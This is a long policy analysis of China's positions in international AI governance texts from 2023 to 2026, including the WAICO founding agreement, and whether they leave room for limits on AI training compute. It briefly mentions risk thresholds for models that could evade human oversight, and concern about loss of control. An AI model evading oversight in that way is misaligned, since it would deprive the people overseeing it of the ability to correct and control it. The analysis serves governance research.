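| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | signed | did not sign | Access, openness and energy use; no limit |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | signed | signed | Voluntary cooperation on spreading AI's benefits; no limit |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | did not sign | did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate"; no limit |

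The Seoul statement came closest to a limit. Its signatories, 27 countries and the European Union, planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Their examples included models that could help terrorists make biological weapons or could evade human oversight. These risk thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a government that accepted them would still have to decide whether to use a compute threshold as a rough early warning.

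China took part in the ministerial meeting in Seoul but did not sign the statement, and it gave no detailed public reason. One possible explanation is that Beijing did not want to commit, even politically, to thresholds that the United States and Britain would largely write. Another is that the summit looked like the kind of exclusive circle Beijing objects to, because the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea and Singapore had adopted their own declaration the day before, without China.

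A leading Chinese company, however, has publicly accepted a conditional limit on AI development. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large models, joined a parallel set of company pledges in Seoul. Under these, each company sets its own risk thresholds and promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below them. The promise is voluntary and has no outside check. The Chinese authorities did not visibly object to Zhipu making it.

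At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was among about 60 countries that signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The statement dealt mostly with access and openness, so China gave up nothing by signing it.

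The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a separate initiative by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, but The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China did. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no common risk limits, so fear of limits cannot explain China's absence. The five texts suggest that Beijing cares at least as much about who drafts a text, and for whom, as about how strict it is, though five texts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

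### Guterres's deadline and China's answer

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking at the end of a special summit on AI safety that the government of Barbados had organised there with the UN. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists three possible starting points: agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

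The next day, Guterres called at the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments would have to define a frontier system before applying such baselines, and they could use a compute threshold to do so. Guterres did not propose a cap on computing power. Others at the Barbados summit wanted more of it for poorer countries, through regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

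China's closest thing to a reply was the speech its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, gave in the same Security Council debate. In Xinhua's accounts, Fu neither accepted nor rejected the one-year deadline, and he did not address independent oversight. He supported the UN as the main channel and wanted it to produce governance frameworks and standards with "broad consensus" (广泛共识). He also defended the "legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes" and warned against "erecting technological barriers", as translated in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

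One sentence in the speech goes a little further than the 2023 Initiative. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Fu called for action on AI's inherent and derived risks, and for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. The Initiative placed this duty on companies and laboratories. Fu's sentence comes in a passage about what all countries should do, so Fu appears to place the duty on states, which have the power to stop a training run. This evidence is limited because it comes from a summary of the speech, and Xinhua's shorter English report omits the sentence while keeping the one about barriers. Still, the speech is a better source than the Initiative for supporters of limits to quote on this point.

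The schedule makes the deadline hard to meet. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, is the only one the resolution provides for before the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. In that session, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

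### Must a limit come from a universal forum?

The first argument for the UN is legitimacy. A cap on training compute would decide which countries may ever build the most powerful models, and most countries have had no say so far. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. China made a similar argument in the 1960s, when it was outside the UN and attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the two superpowers to keep their monopoly.

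If a limit on computing power bound only a few countries, developers could move their largest training runs to the others. An agreement would therefore eventually have to include every country that could host a large data centre, and countries are more likely to accept a rule they helped to write.

A rule that needs the consent of 193 governments may never come into existence. Any of them can hold up a consensus, and most want more computing power. The 2025 draft was weakened from a declaration to common understandings, even though nothing binding was at stake. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues.

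The Assembly does not need unanimity, as it showed when it appointed the Panel over American opposition. But a majority vote is of little use for limiting computing power. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A compute cap that the Assembly adopted against American wishes would leave out three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters, and China would have no reason to restrain itself alone.

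A limit therefore depends most on the consent of the two countries with 90% of that computing power, which can negotiate more easily with each other than among 193 delegations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated this way. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, other countries obtained changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968. A compute limit negotiated the same way would be compatible with China's call for the UN to be the "main channel", because it would still become a general rule through the UN. It would be harder to reconcile with China's attacks on exclusive groups, although Beijing has mostly attacked groups that exclude China.

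The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent for China's conduct. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. China joined in 1991, after the members had agreed to give developing countries later deadlines and to pay their costs of compliance. Every UN member has since joined. Computing power will be harder to give up than chemicals that had affordable substitutes, but China did accept limits drafted by others once the terms allowed for its level of development.

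## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 and its 2026 follow-up

### A plan that nobody signed

China stated its terms for governing AI most fully in the 2025 Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang announced it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy forum in Shanghai, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards organisation ANSI. The White House had published its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. Tsinghua University professor Liang Zheng pointed out in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (2025) that the American plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls on compute. China's plan proposed building more computing power everywhere.

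The 2025 Action Plan has no legal force. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), lists no parties, deadlines or sums of money. It uses "we need to" 26 times and never uses "shall", the usual verb for a treaty obligation. China Daily (2025) credits the plan to China "and global partners", and Liang also mentions partners, but neither names one. The State Council posted the Chinese text (translated by the newsletter Sinocism), so the plan does represent government policy, but it gives regulators no new powers and companies no new duties.

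The plan omits the 2023 Initiative's equal right to develop AI, its complaints about exclusive groups and supply chains, and its duty to keep AI always under human control. The preamble keeps only the word "controllability" from that duty. The plan is therefore milder towards Washington than the Initiative, and less useful to anyone who wants to limit the development of AI.

### Compute as something to build

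In point 4, China wants the world to "speed up the construction" of data centres and "intelligent computing power", the Chinese policy term for compute from AI chips rather than ordinary servers. It also wants to help the global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The call for construction is the plan's strongest clause against a chip inventory limit, because a country that keeps building data centres will eventually reach any ceiling on its chips. It conflicts less with a compute cap, since the plan sets no target for the size of clusters or training runs.

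Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The second phrase is obviously aimed at American export controls. A developer barred by a treaty from training a larger model could call the treaty a barrier too, but the sentence is about cooperation between countries, so export controls fit its meaning better. The call for bold experimentation is more awkward for supporters of limits, because if inspectors had to approve large training runs in advance, they would slow down experiments at the scale where developers know least about the result.

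Point 5 looks more promising, because the drafters want to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste". If ten companies each used 10^25 FLOP to train similar models, they could save nine-tenths of that compute by sharing one model. But point 5 relies on open-source sharing, and the companies would still be free to combine their compute in a single run of 10^26 FLOP, the kind a cap is meant to prevent. The same point limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. Beijing evidently accepts that some technology should not circulate freely, although the plan does not define what is sensitive.

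### What a computing power standard is for

Point 4 also includes a "unified computing power standard system" but does not describe it. A domestic plan of the same year shows what Chinese officials want such standards for. The industry ministry's Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection concerns "public" computing power, which operators offer to outside customers. The ministry wanted standards, identifiers and rules in place by 2026, so that capacity from different owners and different kinds of chip could work as one pool. By 2028, customers should be able to find spare capacity in real time and use it on demand. Pooling has a clear appeal for a country short of chips, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the ways much of China's AI industry is now adapting to that shortage.

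To pool different chips, operators need a common unit, and so would anyone who counted chips for a treaty. The difficulty is that a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are coarser. Suppose that country A holds 500,000 H100s, and country B holds a million domestic chips that each perform 495 trillion operations a second at either precision. Country B's stock is then:

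counted at 16 bits: 1,000,000 × 495 ÷ 990 = 500,000 H100-equivalents

counted at 8 bits: 1,000,000 × 495 ÷ 1,980 = 250,000 H100-equivalents

Under a ceiling of 400,000 H100-equivalents, country A would have to give up a fifth of its chips whether the treaty measured computing power at 16-bit or 8-bit precision. Country B would have to give up a fifth of its chips under the 16-bit measure and none under the 8-bit measure.

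US export rules already measure chips by TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed at each precision by the number of bits and takes the highest result. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Beijing would be unlikely to want a treaty to use a unit from rules it strongly resents. It could more easily accept one that engineers had agreed on at the International Organization for Standardization, one of the bodies that China supports in point 8. A common standard could save governments a long technical dispute if they ever negotiated a limit on chip inventories.

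China wants a computing power standard to get more use out of existing chips, and adopting one would not be a step towards limiting computing power. Countries measure electricity in kilowatt-hours and sell it across borders without having agreed to generate less of it. A common unit also would not help inspectors find chips, which is the hardest part of an inventory. The identifiers in China's domestic plan cover only capacity offered to customers, so they would leave out private company clusters and military ones.

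Pooling compute could make inspection harder. If better connections ever let a developer spread a training run over many small sites, inspectors would learn less from satellite images and power readings. But a platform that allocates compute has to record who used how much, and a regulator could one day use those records to enforce a compute threshold. That would take a separate political decision, and the 2025 Action Plan does not include one.

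### Energy and water standards

The energy standards in point 7 are similar. China proposes that countries "jointly establish AI energy and water efficiency standards" and promote low-power chips and efficient algorithms. Operators must meter their electricity to prove that they are efficient, and inspectors in the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would want the same readings.

But engineers commonly measure efficiency as a ratio, dividing a site's total power by the power that reaches its computers. A site that draws 12 megawatts and delivers 10 to its computers scores 1.2, and so does a site that draws 1,200 megawatts and delivers 1,000. Both could meet the standard although one is a hundred times larger, so an inspector could not tell from the score alone how much compute a site has.

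Success on point 7 would also make limits harder to enforce. If chips were twice as efficient, a data centre at the 10-megawatt threshold for reliable satellite detection could hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000. More efficient algorithms would also weaken a compute cap. Supporters of limits therefore should not count point 7 as a concession, though this is no argument against saving energy.

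### Safety in points 10 and 12

Under point 10, governments should assess risks, build a system for testing AI, share information about threats and develop emergency responses. They should also "explore" tiered management, and traceability systems for AI services, to prevent misuse. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, called the proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

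A compute threshold would fit into the Action Plan's tiered management, as it would under the 2023 Initiative, but the plan offers less support for a cap. Governments could assess a model's risks before its developer trains it, but the Action Plan does not call for this or say what should happen if an assessment goes badly. Traceability might help the police find out which service produced a forged video, but a treaty inspector would need to trace chips and training runs.

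Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country would accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests. China lists these platforms among the ways of helping developing countries, next to joint laboratories and training courses. A government without its own testers would gain access to foreign results, and a Chinese company could sell a model abroad without testing it again in every market.

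Mutual recognition differs from verification, in which a state checks for itself because it does not trust the other side's word. Both require agreement on methods. American and Chinese laboratories that had learned to reproduce each other's test results would have some practice in technical cooperation, but they would still know nothing about models that neither side had submitted. A compute cap depends on finding out about those models.

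### Three texts from July 2026

China released three more texts at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued an eight-part Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) considers it WAICO's to-do list, although the plan does not mention the organisation.

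Computing power is the second of the eight parts. In the Chinese text that Beijing News printed, China proposes to connect AI computing facilities, offer affordable computing services to developing countries and build infrastructure with them that runs on green energy. The move from construction towards services could matter for regulation. If a Kenyan university rents compute from a Chinese company, the company keeps the chips and can see who uses them and for how long, so it can notice misuse more easily than if it had shipped the chips to Kenya. But the plan contains no request for providers to check their customers or report large training runs. Offering these services would also increase the number of chips that Chinese companies need, which would strengthen their objection to an inventory limit.

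The safety part of the plan is narrower than point 10 was a year earlier. It covers cyber threats, emergency cooperation, misuse and research on making AI easier to interpret, but not tiered management. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that a separate plan on AI ethics, released under the guidance of the industry ministry, does include tiered risk control but asks countries to act in light of their national conditions. That wording favours national thresholds, which may differ, over a single international one.

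The third text is the conference's fifteen-point Chair's Statement. By diplomatic custom, the host alone is responsible for such a statement, so the visitors from more than 100 countries and international organisations did not commit themselves to it. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the English version. The statement is the most useful of the three texts to supporters of limits on computing power, but it also restores two of the Initiative's clauses that Beijing could use against them.

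| Subject | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 cooperation plan | 2026 Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Build it faster worldwide | Connect it and offer affordable services to developing countries | Put large clusters where renewable energy is plentiful |
| Computing power standard | Proposed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Tiered management | "Explore" | Not mentioned | "Explore" |
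| Human control | "Controllability" only | "Controllable" only | AI should always remain under human control |
| Leading AI companies | No special duty | No special duty | Prudence in research, guardrails, safe deployment |
| Supply chains | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Keep them stable |

### What changed in a year

China's direction on compute did not change. The Chair's Statement supports large computing clusters and a "token economy". Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes and that companies bill for, so selling more of them requires more chips. The computing power standard has disappeared from the international texts. Beijing gave the idea less prominence but has probably not abandoned it, since connecting facilities across borders would still require common standards.

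On safety, the Chair's Statement goes further than the 2025 Action Plan. It restores the sentence about keeping AI always under human control and links it to laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. In the English version, "we" are responsible for these measures. The Chinese sentence in 每经网's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026) has no subject, which is common in official Chinese, but only governments can pass laws. So China was already moving the duty from companies towards states in July, four months before Fu Cong's speech at the Security Council.

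The more striking addition is the advice in point 8 that "Global leading AI enterprises should advance R&D with prudence", which follows a warning that frontier AI threatens banks, power grids and telephone networks. The 2025 Action Plan contains no such advice. Prudence in research applies before a model exists, which is the stage that a compute cap regulates. But companies are still meant to "advance" R&D, and the other measures in the sentence (guardrails, safe deployment) concern models already trained. The advice may also be aimed mainly at American laboratories, since most leading AI companies are American and DigiChina describes the conference as taking place amid tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures directed at frontier models.

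In point 10 of the 2026 follow-up, China proposes "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale", whereas in 2025 it wanted governments to share information and develop emergency responses. Permanent contacts between governments would be useful in any treaty on compute, for instance to ask about a suspicious data centre. However, point 10 covers only terrorists, extremists and organised crime, not governments that train too large a model.

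The Chair's Statement also revives two themes of the 2023 Initiative that the 2025 plan left out. It says that governments should keep AI supply chains stable and that all countries should have "equal rights, opportunities and rules". The phrase no longer specifies a right to develop AI, which makes it slightly easier to reconcile with a cap on computing power that applies to everyone.

In August, Xinhua published a less encouraging reading, Yao Xu's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026). Yao, a governance researcher at Fudan University, argues that governance "cannot bind continually changing innovation with fixed, unchanging rules". The Statement's term is "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators adjust as the technology changes. A compute threshold that regulators revise every year would satisfy Yao's condition, but a permanent cap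 of 10^24 FLOP would not. A cap that an international body reviewed regularly would fall somewhere in between.

### How much of this is about safety

Chinese commentary supports the charge that safety is a minor part of these texts. China Daily put "aligning AI with development goals" at the centre of the 2025 plan's principles, and Liang wrote that "the ultimate goal of AI governance is development". In its notice for American readers, ANSI listed infrastructure, data security and sustainability among the plan's emphases, but not the safety of AI systems.

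The charge that the 2025 plan neglects safety fails if judged by the space it gives the subject. Point 10, on safety, is the longest of the thirteen points in the official English text, at about 160 words or a tenth of the whole. Four of the fifteen points in the Chair's Statement deal mainly with risks from AI. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international agreement against superintelligence, cites the 2025 plan in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Western governments, meanwhile, have shifted their emphasis away from safety. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) notes that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and that the recent AI summits turned to investment and innovation. The charge fits the 2026 cooperation plan better, because only one of its eight parts deals mainly with safety,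 and that part omits the risk assessment, testing and tiered management found in point 10.

Whether the texts leave room for a limit on computing power depends more on the kind of safety measures they propose than on how much they say about safety. Testing, guardrails and emergency response reduce harm while letting developers continue, and China does not name a condition under which a developer should stop in any of the three main texts. Readers who believe that testing and guardrails are enough can see the texts as serious about safety, but those who believe that nobody yet knows how to control the most capable systems will find little that addresses that problem beyond the advice on prudence.

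China's record in carrying out the 2025 plan also leans towards development. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, said in July 2026 that China had advanced the plan's implementation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In their summary of that work, Yao and colleagues list open-source models, capacity building, digital infrastructure, industrial applications and cooperation with multilateral bodies. They list no safety measure, though they credit China with a revised safety framework at home.

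Chinese companies and laboratories have a mixed record on AI safety. The October 2025 AI Frontiers essay *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that developers renewed voluntary safety commitments at the 2025 conference, but DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known AI companies, did not join them. Around the same time, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a strategy for reducing risks and the results of its own tests on frontier models. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had yet fulfilled them.

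## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its founding agreement

### From proposal to treaty

The 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and the Chair's Statement of July 2026 are not binding, but the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based on a treaty and will have a council of member states that can take decisions by vote. If a Chinese proposal ever leads to an international rule on computing power, WAICO is an obvious place for that to happen.

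Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the conference where he also announced the 2025 Action Plan. Early press reports focused on rule-making. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a body that would set "inclusive standards on safety, ethics and interoperability" as a counterweight to Western regulation. By June 2026 Beijing was presenting it mainly as a way to spread AI. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, called it a response to poorer countries that wanted help closing the "digital and intelligent divide". The founding agreement covers both rule-making and the spread of AI, and much of the disagreement about the organisation is over which matters more.

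On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN Secretary-General attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported, and by 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

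Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature decided to ratify it on 6 November. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that China was the first country to do so and spoke of preparations to set up the organisation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The agreement then needed two more ratifications. Until it enters into force, there is no Council for signatories to sit on, and the general law of treaties only requires them to avoid acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) praised China for ratifying in less than four months, because cooperation on AI "cannot wait".

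### Xi's speech of 17 July

The day after the signing, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference and announced that WAICO had been established. According to Yicai, his central message was that countries should put people first, so that AI becomes a source of common prosperity and common *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security". In the same speech, Xi called for measures against loss of control.

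A supporter of limits might hope that the new organisation would take up the second theme. Officials described its work two days later, and they didn't mention loss of control. According to Xinhua's report of 19 July, which does not name them, the organisation has three priorities:

1. It will help developing countries with training, joint research and access to AI services.
2. It will match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support "AI+", the Chinese policy of putting AI to work throughout the economy.
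3. It will support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

The same officials said that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development. Read literally, the phrase leaves room for restrictions that members consider necessary. But its purpose was to persuade hesitant governments to sign, and a government that signed because of it would have good reason to feel misled if the Council later proposed a compute cap. Although the assurance appears in a news report and has no legal force, it is the clearest official indication of what Beijing told countries they were joining.

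### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 members as of August. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). The larger members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Ethiopia, South Africa and Iran. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. On current figures, their share of the world's population is closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

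The members' share of the world's computing power is much smaller. By the UN Panel's figures, even if every cluster outside the United States belonged to a member, the organisation would cover only 25% of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters, and China would hold three-fifths of that. The members' actual share is smaller, and China's portion of it larger, because some of those clusters belong to non-members in Europe, Japan and the richest Gulf states.

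No member of the G7, the European Union or NATO was on the August list, nor were South Korea, Australia or India. The list leaves out the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where the chip industry's main suppliers are based. Without them, the organisation could not count new chips as they leave the factory, except those that China makes itself.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek lawyer who wrote one of the first legal commentaries on the agreement, thinks some countries will never be interested in joining because they already have binding rules of their own, such as the EU's AI Act. That doesn't explain why the United States, which has no such federal law, also stayed out. Its rivalry with China is a likelier reason.

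Three of the five countries named in the American chip rule of November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) had already signed the agreement in July. The rule gives them another reason to want a supplier other than the United States, which adds to the appeal of membership.

Magliveras also mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. The membership only partly supports this. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Iran and Indonesia belong to both, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were not WAICO members in August. India's absence matters most because India itself wants to speak for developing countries on AI and hosted the February 2026 AI summit.

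### What the agreement provides

The table sets out the main articles, as Magliveras describes them, and what each would mean for a limit on computing power.

| Article | Content | Relevance to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes: AI for everyone, a fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, wider access, joint action on risks | The purpose on risks is broad enough to cover one |
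| 3 | Six functions, all in the civilian domain | None concerns inspection, licensing or limits |
| 5 and 6 | A Council that decides, a Secretariat, and any subsidiary bodies the Council sets up | A working group could study the subject |
| 7 | Decisions by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of members present and voting | No single member could veto one |
| 9 | Money from members, donors and the organisation's own projects | No budget set aside for inspectors |
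| 10 | Any state may apply, and the Council approves new members | The United States could join |
| 15 | In force after three ratifications | A very small group could write the first rules |
| 17 | Withdrawal after at least one year's notice | A member could leave to escape one |

Article 3 lists six functions: match supply and demand among members; cooperate on capacity building; "align and coordinate" development strategies, governance rules and technical standards; cooperate on research and open-source software; promote global governance in step with the UN; and work with other international organisations. Article 2 commits members to address AI risks together, but none of these functions is specifically devoted to safety work, such as testing models or investigating accidents.

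Keeping the organisation to civilian AI lets members avoid a debate about their armed forces. Any limit it set on computing power would also exclude military AI, the same gap left by the civilian remit of the UN bodies.

The organisation's financial rules are unusual. Members pay annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and the Council may take their level of development into account. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals and earn income from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services, including to non-members. Gifts need the Council's approval and may not distort the organisation's purposes. These conditions would matter a great deal if the organisation ever regulated large AI companies, which are also the most likely corporate donors.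 Income from AI projects would give the organisation a further reason not to restrict them.

### The voting arithmetic

The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it fails "after every effort has been exhausted", it can vote, provided that two-thirds of all members are present. A proposal then passes with two-thirds of those present and voting. Countries can't cast fractions of a vote, so both results have to be rounded up:

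quorum with 29 members: 29 × 2/3 = 19.3, so 20 members

votes needed at that quorum: 20 × 2/3 = 13.3, so 14 members

Magliveras puts the two-thirds majority at 13 votes, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20. He would be right if one of the twenty members abstained and the Council followed UN practice, which doesn't count abstaining members as voting, because two-thirds of 19 rounds up to 13. The Council may or may not adopt that practice in its rules of procedure.

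| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

China therefore can't block a decision alone. With all 38 members voting, it would need twelve allies to stop a proposal that the others supported. At least on paper, this is a real concession from the country that proposed the organisation and will host it. But the other members are unlikely to outvote China on anything important, because they must seek consensus first and they hope to get money and technology from China.

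Magliveras worries most about the case of only three members. By his count, one vote could then carry a decision, and the organisation "would be transformed into a bilateral arrangement". With two members present, a decision would in fact need both votes unless one abstained, but his concern about a tiny Council is sound. The Council has to adopt financial regulations and, presumably, rules of procedure. If it met as soon as the agreement entered into force, China and one other country could settle these before most signatories had ratified, and changing them later would take a two-thirds majority. Beijing could avoid the problem by waiting for more countries to ratify before it calls the first meeting.

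### Could the Council adopt a compute rule?

If a member asked the Council to forbid civilian training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the proposal would fit the organization's purpose of addressing AI risks together, and a two-thirds majority could pass it. It is much less clear that the ban would be binding.

International organisations have only the powers their members give them, plus those they need to carry out their functions. The International Court of Justice applied this principle strictly in 1996, when the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether the use of nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but declined to answer because their legality was outside the WHO's functions. Since a general purpose is not enough, governments that want an organisation to make binding rules usually write that power into its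 founding treaty. The WHO's constitution allows its assembly to adopt binding regulations on quarantine and a few other listed subjects, and members who object in time can opt out.

Magliveras is more open to the idea that WAICO could make law. He raises the possibility that it could produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a new treaty, but he does not connect this to any article, and none of the six functions obviously supports it. Aligning and coordinating rules means bringing together rules that members make for themselves. A Council decision on a compute cap would most likely be a recommendation, and governments that wanted a binding cap would have to amend the agreement or negotiate a separate protocol.

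Even a binding cap would apply only to members, and it would bind companies only if their governments passed laws. Since China has most of the members' computing power, and probably nearly all of their largest training runs, the cap would in effect be a Chinese limit on Chinese developers, while American companies could carry on as before. Beijing would have no reason to accept this, and if the other members insisted, it could leave after a year's notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, so members would at least have more time to respond.

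A compute threshold would be much easier. The Council could recommend that each member require its developers to register training runs above an agreed size, and members could reasonably describe this as the alignment of governance rules. For years, though, most member countries would have no training runs large enough to register.

A chip inventory limit would cap the number of chips each member may hold. This would work against Article 2, which commits members to widening access to AI technology, and against the platform for matching supply and demand, which is meant to help members get more of that technology.

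The Council would have the clearest authority over the organisation's own services. If members obtain computing power through the matching platform, the Council could set conditions for using it. It might require customers to declare any training run above 10^25 FLOP and to test the resulting model. A country that rejected the condition could buy computing power elsewhere, so the rule would be more like a contract term than a law. Nobody has proposed such a condition, but it would require no new treaty and no foreign inspections beyond the usage information the seller already has.

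### What "align and coordinate" could grow into

The third function is the most likely to expand. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of mostly post-Soviet states, summarises it more firmly as "harmonizing technical standards" (RCC). Standards can acquire force without a vote to make them binding. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards run by two UN agencies, was voluntary when governments began it in the 1960s. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization's rules have treated it as a benchmark, so a country that follows it has a strong defence if others challenge its food regulations.

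Similarly, WAICO members might adopt the computing power standard that China proposed in 2025, and governments could later use it in a treaty. But engineers in the United States, Europe and Taiwan would not have helped to write it, and the US government would probably trust a unit of measurement agreed in Shanghai less than one from the International Organization for Standardization.

It is doubtful that WAICO will move from sharing technology to checking how countries use it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did, though supporters of limits could hope for this. Governments founded the nuclear agency in 1957 partly to help countries build reactors, and it later became the inspectorate for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But its statute had allowed it to inspect materials it supplied from the beginning, so the treaty extended an existing power. Both the United States and the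 Soviet Union were also founding members. WAICO has neither inspection powers nor American participation, and its members joined on the assurance that it would not hold them back.

A rule could also come from the UN. Under Article 3, the organisation should promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. If the UN adopted the common baselines for frontier systems that the Secretary-General has called for, WAICO would be a natural place to help developing countries apply them, including any compute threshold they contained. This would fit China's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, but the UN has not adopted such baselines.

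### A development agency or a vehicle for influence

Chinese officials present WAICO as help for countries that have so far benefited little from AI. The order of its three priorities supports this account, as does its membership, which is mostly countries with few chips and few AI engineers. SESEC calls the organisation a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which follows the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. On this view, WAICO's lack of safety functions is no cause for suspicion, because a country without reliable electricity for its data centres has more urgent problems than frontier models.

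Chinese commentators go further and contrast the organisation with American policy. A Chinese research institute, summarised in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, describes two paths for governing AI, a Chinese one that is multilateral, open-source and inclusive, and an American one that consists of export controls and exclusive groups. The comparison is unfair because it sets China's stated aims for an organisation that has barely begun against controls that the United States already enforces. But it helps to explain how Beijing sees WAICO. It would be awkward for an organisation conceived as the opposite of American chip restrictions to introduce its own.

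Critics see WAICO as a way for China to spread its standards and gain influence. Magliveras cites A. Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) for the suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the paper two months before the signing. Magliveras asks how the UN Dialogue could leave WAICO out if it produced serious rules, and how the UN Panel could avoid building on WAICO's work if governments asked the Panel to draft a legal instrument. The Panel doesn't have that task, since its reports may not prescribe policy. But 38 governments that had already agreed on a common position in Shanghai would carry weight in a UN negotiation.

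SESEC, which has a professional interest in Chinese standards, compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks, without answering, whether its open structure will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Most members have limited technical capabilities, so they would often depend on Chinese engineers to draft the documents they vote on.

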